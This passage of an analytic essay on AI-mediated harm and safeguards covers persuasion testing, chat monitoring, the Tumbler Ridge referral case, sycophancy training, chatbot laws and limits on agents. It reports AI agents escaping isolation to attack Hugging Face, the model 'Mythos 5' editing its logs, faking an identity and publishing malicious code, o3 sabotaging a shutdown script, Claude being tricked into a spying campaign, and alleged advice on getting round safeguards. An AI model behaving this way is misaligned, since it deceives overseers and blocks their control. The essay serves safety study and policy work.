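An agent can act only through its tools, so it leaves a record of tool calls, network traffic and changed files. An investigator can read these in order and find the action that did the damage. When an AI causes harm by influencing someone, the evidence is a conversation that may look ordinary message by message and a person who may not know he was influenced. In the book-buying experiment, participants rarely worked out which books the chatbot was pushing. The harm also happens later and somewhere else, so the company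 that holds the conversation doesn't see the man buying bolt cutters, and the shopkeeper who sells them hasn't read the conversation.

When an AI causes harm both directly and through people, it leaves evidence of both. That probably helped outsiders catch the agent in AISI's July 2026 test, since they could inspect its code as well as its messages.

### Testing on simulated people

Experiments with real participants are slow and expensive, so researchers often test a model's persuasiveness on another language model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models this way in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. In one test the persuader tried to reverse another model's opinion, and in a second it tried to change another model's vote. Every persuader moved its target's opinion in the intended direction in at least 82 percent of conversations, and two did so in 98.8 percent.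 The success rate for changing votes ranged from 65.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 94.4 percent for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8.

These rates are suspiciously high, even given that the opinion test counted any movement in the right direction as success. The two tests also produced different rankings of which models are dangerous. Doubao ranked last in the first test but top in the second, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results across all ten models is only about 0.1.

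Liu and colleagues then retrained two small models to resist persuasion, using 9,566 records of human behaviour. With the same persuaders as before, the average change of opinion fell by 62 percent in one model and 49 percent in the other. This is encouraging if the concern is one agent persuading another. It also means that a persuasion score depends heavily on how easily the target is persuaded, which is a problem if the target is meant to represent a person.

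In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) checked how closely simulated people match real ones. They had GPT-5 argue with Americans about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked each person to rate the claim after every message. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then moved part of the way back, a split that the average change would not show.

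The researchers then replaced the participants with language models. A model told only to play a person was very easy to persuade. On average, its view shifted more when the persuader just repeated that the claim was true (or false) than when GPT-5 argued the point. In one case, GPT-5's arguments shifted its view by less than 1 point out of 100, while the repeated sentence shifted it by 89. The repeated sentence ranked second of six persuaders, ahead of four leading models.

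Their own simulator gives each imaginary person a small network of connected beliefs. Someone's view of social media might depend, for example, on whether he thinks short videos reduce attention spans. The software splits each message into separate claims and uses them to raise or lower related beliefs, which also changes belief in the main claim. A language model then writes a reply that fits the updated beliefs. The repeated sentence came last against this simulator. A language model acting as judge gave the simulator's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the plain simulation.

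On a stricter check, however, the new simulator barely did better than the plain one. The researchers started each simulator from a real person's beliefs and compared the result with the beliefs similar people had ended up with. The average error was 0.143 for the new simulator and 0.145 for the plain one. The simulator also leaves out trust and long acquaintance, which probably matter most for someone who has talked to the same chatbot for months. A developer could reasonably use simulated people to notice that a new model is much more manipulative than the last one, but should not put the resulting percentages into a risk model as if they came from real people.

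Tests can also miss behaviour that is plainly visible in a model's replies. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and, as OpenAI later admitted, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's checks before release included no specific test for sycophancy and did not catch the behaviour. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

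### Reviewing conversations

Once a model is in use, its developer can search real conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan what ChatGPT users write and do for signs of trouble. Trained staff review whatever the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

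Harmful content is easiest to detect when it has a fixed form. Software can recognise a known image of child abuse from its digital fingerprint, which may partly explain the 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of 2026. Fingerprint matching can't detect the point at which a chatbot's sympathy with an angry user turns into encouragement, because that change has no fixed form.

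Developers also tend to find only what they look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when this began happening in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress, so they missed how common it was. Staffing also limits detection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

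AI can do some of the work of reading conversations for signs of harm. OpenAI has used AI judges to examine millions of conversations for cases where its models served users badly, and some of the problems they found seemed imperceptible to the users. People can't report influence they don't notice, so complaint forms won't reveal it. This kind of influence is also the hardest to verify, because the users can't confirm that it happened.

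A slow change in someone's beliefs may happen over dozens of conversations, none of them alarming on its own. OpenAI now carries short safety summaries from one conversation to another, and found that they improved the safety of GPT-5.5 Instant's responses by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note that a user had talked about killing someone could affect how the chatbot treats him later.

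Outsiders can test these systems only by pretending to be at risk. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but received no parental alerts. If the software can miss explicit statements, it will presumably miss many subtler ones. No developer can review how someone uses a freely available model on their own computer.

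### Following influence operations across platforms

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. The AI developer may see someone drafting the posts, and the social media company may see fake accounts publishing them, but neither can see what readers think afterwards.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), its February threat report, describes an operation that investigators found because the operator was careless. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that the same user also asked for help editing status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Those reports, which a more careful operator would not have shared with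 an American company, gave OpenAI evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) notes that several of the banned accounts used ChatGPT alongside other tools, so even a good investigation by one company may uncover only part of an operation.

In April 2025, Anthropic described a more automated operation. A commercial service had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on Facebook and X for several clients. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral.

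To judge whether such an operation matters, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 before he joined the company. The scale runs from category 1, for operations that stay within one community on one platform, to category 6, for those that provoke a policy response or other concrete action, or include a call for violence. It measures how far material spreads, which is much easier to observe than whether it persuaded anybody.

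Traditional tracing relies on coincidences. If two unrelated accounts post the same link within the same minute once in 1,000 posts, the chance of this happening five times in a row is one in a thousand trillion, so when two accounts do it, someone is probably controlling both. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, 2026) warns that AI could remove these coincidences. It describes groups of agents with lasting identities and memories that coordinate towards a goal while varying what they say and adapting to how people react. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus without any two of its accounts posting the same sentence.

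The agents in a swarm still have to work toward the same goal, and Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for statistically unusual coordination. But real campaigners also coordinate, so software that looks for groups of accounts with the same cause and a sudden burst of activity will also flag, for example, a tenants' association whose building has just flooded.

### Looking for effects in whole populations

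Surveys could in principle reveal influence that nobody can see in a single conversation. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 people each year whether violence against some group is justified, and about 5 percent say yes. Chance alone would typically change that figure by 0.3 percentage points from one year to the next. In a country with 100 million adults, a real increase of 0.3 points would mean 300,000 more people who approve of violence, and the researchers could not distinguish it from noise. Even a clear increase would not show that chatbots were responsible, because other events that year could have caused it.

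Following the same people over time gives more information. MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 volunteers for four weeks and found that the heaviest chatbot users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, though this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that some people at OpenAI thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and that the company took months to act on a suggestion to prompt users to take breaks.

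Comparing model versions takes fewer resources. The same laboratory found that a newer model did significantly better in simulated mental health crisis conversations. This shows that the chatbot's behaviour improved, but a developer would need something like the staggered release described earlier to find out whether fewer people come to harm.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

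On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself, as DW reports.

According to a letter from O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, to Canada's AI minister, automated software had detected her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, and sent it to human reviewers. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Roughly a dozen employees looked at the material and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a highly critical account by the law firm Edelson. OpenAI argued in its defence that too many referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced.

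The attacker had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but found this account only after police released her name.

What ChatGPT told the attacker is still only alleged. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it says were the conversations, without describing its sources. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) says that in these conversations ChatGPT vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the attacker on getting round its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) adds a further allegation, that the chatbot advised her on assembling and using weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If the allegations are true, the monitoring failed to stop the model's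 own replies as well as to identify a dangerous user.

OpenAI no longer requires a user to mention a target, a means and a time before it considers a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it found it today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause accounts after several of these. Ending a conversation may prevent some harm, but it also cuts off the record of what the user was planning.

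These changes have not satisfied everyone. The province's premier called an apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that seven families of people killed or injured in the attack are suing the company.

Judging the rule behind the June 2025 decision requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying at the time and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone, not just what happened in February. The case for calling the police about all such accounts is very strong if there were ten of them, but much less clear if there were 10,000. Nobody can be sure, either, that a police visit eight months beforehand would have prevented the attack.

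### A hundred thousand false alarms

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A detector catches 95 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. It then flags

0.95 × 1,000 = 950

dangerous people and

0.001 × 99,999,000 = 99,999

harmless ones. That is about 101,000 people in all, of whom 0.94 percent are dangerous. The detector sounds excellent, but more than 99 of every 100 people it flags have done nothing to worry about.

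A better catch rate would hardly change this. If the detector caught all 1,000 dangerous users, the share would rise only to 0.99 percent. The rate of false alarms matters far more:

| Harmless users wrongly flagged | People flagged in total | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,940 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 100,949 | 0.94% |
| 0.01% | 10,950 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 1,950 | 49% |

These figures apply if the detector screens each person once. If it screens everyone weekly with the same error rate, it will produce about 5.2 million false alarms a year.

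Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers recognise 90 percent of the dangerous people they see and clear 99 percent of the harmless ones, they would pass on 855 dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 46 percent of the people on the final list would be dangerous. At ten minutes a case, the work would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly nine people working for a year, which a large company can easily afford. However, 145 of the 1,000 dangerous users would now go undetected.

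That calculation is probably too optimistic, because the software and the reviewers work from the same text. If a novelist's murder scene looks enough like a plan for the software to flag it, a reviewer may mistake it for one too. Evidence from outside the conversation, such as a recent gun purchase, would be far more useful than a second opinion on the text. The police can often get such evidence, but a chatbot company usually can't.

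### When to tell the police

A simple formula shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the probability that a person would carry out an attack, a the chance that the police would then prevent it, L the loss from an attack, and C the harm of an unnecessary police visit. A referral does more good than harm if

p × a × L > (1 − p) × C.

If an attack is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary visit and the police would stop one attack in five, p has to exceed about 5 percent to justify a visit. The unreviewed flags above fall well short of this, and the reviewed ones easily exceed it. But if the feared attack is a school shooting, 10,000 may be a better ratio than 100, and the formula would then justify sending officers to all 101,000 people.

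Most people would recoil from that, and limited police time is only part of the reason. The total harm grows faster than the number of visits. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) points out that users may stop confiding in a chatbot once they expect it to report them, and people who need help would then be harder to find. APPSO compares the dilemma to the Tarasoff case, in which California's courts decided that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a reviewer at OpenAI has only what the user typed.

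American law lets companies voluntarily disclose a user's data in an emergency but sets no detailed standard for when they should, so companies choose their own thresholds. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two cases within six weeks in which Anthropic reported users to the police, and complains that the company has published no threshold. In Canada, the AI minister wants companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", a standard that would be hard to turn into a numerical threshold.

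Some referrals have helped. In 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had described to ChatGPT plans to kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. She had kept screenshots of his threatening messages, so detectives did not have to rely on the chat logs alone. They arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

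The police file in that case contained the man's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that a Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint about another referral, which led to his client spending 54 days in custody. The user's messages alone may be enough to establish a threat, but not to find out whether the chatbot encouraged the user. Without knowing that, nobody can count the case as human-mediated harm or rule it out.

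Rijo also notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its 200 referrals and did not disclose how many led to arrests. That pace would mean about 800 referrals a year. The earlier illustration assumed that, among a billion users, 500 people a year who had told a chatbot about a grudge or a violent thought went on to kill. If the real number is similar, 800 referrals could include nearly all of the killers and a modest number of false alarms, or they could miss nearly all of the killers and consist almost entirely of harmless people. The safety report OpenAI has promised for early 2027 would show which is the case only if it includes the outcome of each referral.

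### When direct action goes unnoticed

An agent's logs are useful only if someone reads them in time. In a separate incident in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, reports that OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Australian government took much longer to learn about the Medicare breach.

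Agents can also make their logs misleading. Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when people challenged it. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human attackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing and split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. The campaign was detected partly because Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. Request speed wouldn't reveal a chatbot that slowly radicalizes one user.

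False alarms are a problem here too. If a developer's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, the developer will get 10,000 false alarms a day. But it can pause an agent, which it can't do with a user, while it inspects what the agent did. It can then run the task again, so a false alarm usually results in only some lost work.

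## Choosing safeguards for each kind of harm

The estimate for the invented water case is the product of four numbers, so halving any one of them halves the expected number of disasters, from 0.01 a year to 0.005. This holds whether a developer makes its chatbot less flattering or the water company makes sabotage harder by fitting a better lock at its treatment works. But changing the chatbot affects a million users, nearly all of them harmless, while the lock inconveniences a few dozen employees. The lock also works against a saboteur who never used a chatbot, but it protects only one waterworks, and he can go to another.

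### Training models to disagree

Developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot by first training it on example answers, then usually rewarding it for answers that people or other models rate higher. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes more of chatbots' sycophancy to the examples, whereas researchers have tended to attribute it to the rewards, since people like agreement. In several families of openly available models, training on examples generally added more sycophancy than any other stage, and the models became much more likely to validate users' feelings and avoid direct advice. The raw models already tended to accept the user's framing of a problem, and later training changed this little. In the water case, most of the harm comes from the chatbot accepting the user's framing without checking whether anyone is poisoning the water.

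*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Raw models rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected, but every version with further training did. When the user proposed a different answer, most of these further-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A chatbot that is almost certain the water is safe may therefore change its answer as easily as one that is guessing.

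Further training can reduce sycophancy. OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. A model might do well on such a test by learning what earns a good score, so early results from real traffic are more reassuring. In that traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common with free users and 75 percent with paying ones.

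Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't. Anthropic built practice conversations for training around the ways people push back. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, since much else changed between the two models.

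The test was hard because Anthropic gave the new model the first part of real conversations in which older models had flattered the user, as if it had written those replies itself. A chatbot that has been agreeing with the water saboteur for weeks is in a similar position.

Halving the rate of sycophancy doesn't halve the chance that a determined user gets a chatbot to agree with him. Suppose a chatbot endorses a theory of his in 25 percent of conversations and he tries five times. If the conversations are independent, the probability of at least one endorsement is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. Halving the rate to 12.5 percent lowers that probability only to 49 percent. He can also switch to another company's chatbot.

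*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a different method. The researchers take a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is, and add a line in which the user says he likes a wrong answer. They then train the model to respond to the altered question as it did to the plain one. They use the model's own answers as targets because answers from an older model could teach it outdated habits. The method needs a plain version of each question, though, and it's hard to say what that would be for a three-month conversation.

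Training a model not to manipulate people might reduce the harm less than hoped. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini was about as persuasive on policy questions when told not to deceive people as when told to manipulate them. A model trained this way would still be able to make honest-looking arguments from selected facts.

Uplift needs a different approach, since someone who wants to disable a water treatment plant can lie about why they are asking. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to consider how dangerous its answer would be instead of guessing the user's motives. The model can then explain in general terms how disinfection works while leaving out the steps for stopping it. OpenAI found that this approach made the model more helpful overall than refusal training did, and made its remaining failures less severe.

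### Companion-chatbot laws

Most of the legal safeguards in chatbot products protect children and people at risk of suicide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

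New York has had a similar law since November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out a duty to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. Users of any age must be told at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state can impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law.

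Both states went further in autumn 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that California's SB 1119 requires operators to determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. For children, operators must assess risks before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits, and turn off notifications and memory of past conversations by default. Most of these duties begin in July 2027. Only a parent can change the defaults, according to the California State Senate.

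New York's new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates what a chatbot may say to anyone under 18. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that it prohibits a dozen features, including flattery, encouragement of secrecy and suggestions that the chatbot is a real person with emotions. The New York State Senate's text also forbids the chatbot from using personal details that the child gave in an earlier session or more than 12 hours earlier.

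Nobody yet knows whether these laws work. California's first annual reports are due from July 2027, and they will count crisis referrals but not record what happened to the people referred. A higher count could mean better detection or more users in crisis. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists three states whose laws are in force and nine whose laws start in 2027. Researchers could use the different start dates to compare rates of self-harm between states, unless companies make the same changes everywhere at once.

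Even if the laws work as intended, they would do little about the water saboteur, who is an adult and threatens other people. New York's ban on flattery is the most relevant to his case but covers only minors. Break reminders every three hours also seem too infrequent to prevent persuasion, because conversations in the largest experiments changed people's opinions in nine minutes.

The effect of limiting memory is harder to predict. Personal information made chatbots barely more persuasive in those experiments, but the experiments covered only single conversations with strangers. Memory may matter far more to someone who regards the chatbot as a friend. It can also protect people, as OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to. New York's 12-hour rule could hinder these summaries, depending on how courts interpret it.

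Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age checks, content limits and bans have proved ineffective on social media. She prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls can also fail, as the missing alerts in the tests of ChatGPT's teen accounts show.

### Warning people and training them

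*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't reliably make it less persuasive. Warnings about bias have been similarly unreliable, and in the book-buying experiment a warning and labels barely changed what people chose. Labels might help more against an agent that poses as a colleague, but an agent willing to invent a human identity is unlikely to label itself.

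Fan and colleagues tried teaching people how a language model works by having them act as one. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants picked the next word in a sentence, imitated example answers and chose the reply that would earn a higher reward. Some exercises involved persuasive messages. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 American participants then met an AI agent that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no good reason, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones.

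The tutorial cut the odds that the agent succeeded by 42 percent, with a plausible range of about 4 to 65 percent. Without the tutorial, 32.4 percent of people agreed to pay the agent that had no good reason for asking. If the average effect applied to that scenario, the share would fall to about 22 percent. The money was imaginary, so people may have been more generous than with their own. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted a day.

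It's also unclear why the tutorial worked. People who took it scored higher on a questionnaire about understanding AI, but those scores didn't predict who resisted persuasion, so another tutorial that raised the scores might not help people resist it. The tutorial also led people to give less to the charity and accept the recommended hotels less often, so it seems to have made them harder to persuade in general.

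### A second approver

Institutions can protect people from persuasion by making sure that no single person's mistake is enough. Suppose that an agent wants remote access to the water company's controls, that two engineers must both approve it, and that each wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad requests. If p is that error rate and ρ is the correlation between the two engineers' errors, the chance that both accept a bad request is

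p² + ρp(1 − p).

If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and 4 percent of bad requests get through. If ρ is 0.5, the figure is

0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12,

or 12 percent, three times as many. At a correlation of 1 the engineers always make the same mistakes, and the second adds nothing.

The engineers' errors can be correlated even if they don't talk to each other, because some bad requests are more convincing than others. Suppose that one bad request in three is convincing, and that each engineer accepts 60 percent of the convincing ones and none of the others. Each engineer then accepts 20 percent of all bad requests. Both accept 36 percent of the convincing ones, which is 12 percent of the total.

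Without a persuader, the engineers' mistakes mostly have separate causes, such as one being tired and the other knowing little about pumps. An agent that tries to persuade both gives them a common reason to be wrong, such as the same forged sensor reading. It can also try several stories on the first engineer and take only the successful one to the second, adding that her colleague has already agreed. Mythos 5 did something similar when it created a second identity to vouch for its code. If the agent improves until all its requests are as convincing as the best third, each engineer's error rate rises to 60 percent, and 36 percent of bad requests get through.

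A company can make the approvers' mistakes less correlated by giving them different work. One engineer could read the pump's gauge in person while the other checks who sent the request, and neither should see the other's decision before making their own. Replacing one of them with an AI reviewer would help only if it makes different mistakes. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might accept the same bad argument.

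### Separate channels, delays and tired reviewers

Confirming a request through a separate channel means checking it by a route the requester doesn't control, such as calling a number from the company's own directory. In 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call. He had suspected the original email, but the call seemed to show the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them AI-generated. The call couldn't verify the request because the fraudsters had arranged it. He discovered the fraud when he later contacted head office, and doing so before sending the money would have taken minutes.

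Delays help if a decision depends on a mood or on a story that other people can check. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) compared American states over several decades and estimated that a wait of a few days cut gun homicides by about 17 percent. An engineer who has to wait a day before opening remote access has time to mention the request to someone. In the 2025 experiments, most of a chatbot's effect on opinions also faded within a month. A delay would help much less with a man who talks to the same chatbot every evening, and some decisions, such as how to respond to a missile warning, can't wait.

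All these checks rely on people who may stop paying attention. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching images missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half the images, but 30 percent when targets appeared in one image in 100. Malicious requests are probably far rarer than that. Airports deal with this problem by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, and a company could similarly send its approvers fake malicious requests.

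Asking for fewer approvals would also help. An engineer who handles 200 requests in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If only four of the requests could cause irreversible harm and software handles the rest, she has two hours for each of the four. Identifying those four is difficult, particularly if an agent can split a dangerous action into harmless-looking parts.

### Checks in the physical world

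Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence normally has to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening works without the company having to detect whether a chatbot radicalized the customer, a model gave him the skills, or an AI agent placed the order.

The screening has had serious gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had sent them. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins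 most likely to work.

A high detection rate at most companies is not enough if an attacker can choose where to buy. If nine suppliers in ten screen perfectly, someone who tries five at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding one that doesn't screen, and he can improve his odds by asking around. The case for making screening compulsory is therefore much stronger than for improving the software at firms that already use it.

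Water plants have similar checks. In February 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had used remote access to raise the setting for lye in the town's water from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it. The altered water would have taken at least a day to reach customers, and officials said that sensors would have raised an alarm first. A former city manager later said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. The operator, the delay and the sensors would be equally useful against an intruder, an employee's mistake or an AI agent.

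### Restraining an agent

The usual safeguards against direct AI action limit what an agent can do, regardless of its goals. An operator can let it read a water plant's sensors but not change any settings, block its internet access except for a few approved addresses, and keep its shutdown controls out of its reach. In one example from OpenAI, once GPT-5 has called a connected service, such as a user's email, it can browse only stored copies of web pages. This prevents a malicious page from getting the model to send out private data through a live request.

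These limits fail if someone misconfigures them, as happened before Mythos 5 published its malicious package. Instructions are a much weaker barrier, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in AISI's replays even when researchers told it not to. Liu and colleagues found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection when agents could add to their own memory and tools.

Training can make an agent less likely to test its limits. OpenAI gave a GPT-5 model tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. When its browsing tools were broken, it gave deceptive answers 11 percent of the time, versus 61 percent for the older o3. Such training might have helped in July 2026, when faulty instructions made success within the rules nearly impossible. But two of OpenAI's later models still tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in AISI's simulations, so such training can't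 replace a closed network connection.

AI can also repair the software that an agent might attack. Liu and colleagues had one AI attack a website while another fixed the flaws it found. After five rounds, the defender stopped 90 percent of attacks without breaking the site. AI systems that only cooperated disabled the service instead of fixing the flaw in up to 60 percent of cases.

To stop an agent, somebody must first notice that it has gone wrong, which took OpenAI a week in the Hugging Face attack. The agent must also be unable to prevent the shutdown. When Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested o3 in 2025, the model often sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, though it did so much less often when instructed to allow the shutdown.

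A developer can withdraw a chatbot as quickly as it can stop an agent. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Stopping an agent ends its attack unless it has left something running elsewhere, but withdrawing a chatbot doesn't change what its users already believe.

| Safeguard | Human-mediated harm | Mixed cases | Direct AI action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | Probably helps | Little effect | No |
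| Age checks and break reminders | Unproven | No | No |
| AI labels | Little effect | Only if the agent is honest | No |
| AI-literacy training | Helped in one short test | Might help | No |
| Second approver or separate channel | Against insiders only | Yes | No |
| Enforced delays | For hasty decisions | Yes | If someone is watching |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sensors and physical limits on equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
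| Limited permissions and network access | No | Partly | Yes |
| Stopping the system | Only before users are convinced | If someone notices in time | If someone notices in time |

Labels and break reminders do the least to prevent either kind of harm, yet they are among the most common legal requirements, probably because they are cheap and easy to verify. The safeguards that work against both kinds are mostly physical, and people outside AI companies usually run them, so a government that regulated only AI developers would miss most of them.

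### What the safeguards cost

Some people object that it is paternalistic to protect adults from conversations they have chosen. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain a person to prevent harm to others but not for his own good. By that standard, safeguards against the water saboteur are easier to justify than safeguards against a user who is harming only himself. But a developer can't tell in advance which user is the saboteur, so it restricts nearly everyone because of a few. Some of those restricted have nowhere else to go, such as the users Anthropic found who had turned to Claude because they could not get or afford a professional.

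Broad definitions make this problem worse. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objects that a bill against unsafe chatbot features would also cover homework tutors, accessibility tools and coding assistants. The New York State Senate's text refers to "AI companions", which sounds narrower, but some of its prohibitions are still vague. ABC News quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, it may be unclear whether a chatbot tutor that praises a child's essay is teaching well or breaking the law.

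Vague rules about what a chatbot may say also raise free-speech problems in the United States. In Brown v Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In Free Speech Coalition v Paxton (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which contain material that states may already keep from children. Flattery is more like violent video games than pornography, so New York's ban on it looks more vulnerable than California's age checks, unless courts decide that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech. Rules about permissions and network access for agents, or about lye settings, are much less of a problem because they restrict actions rather than speech.

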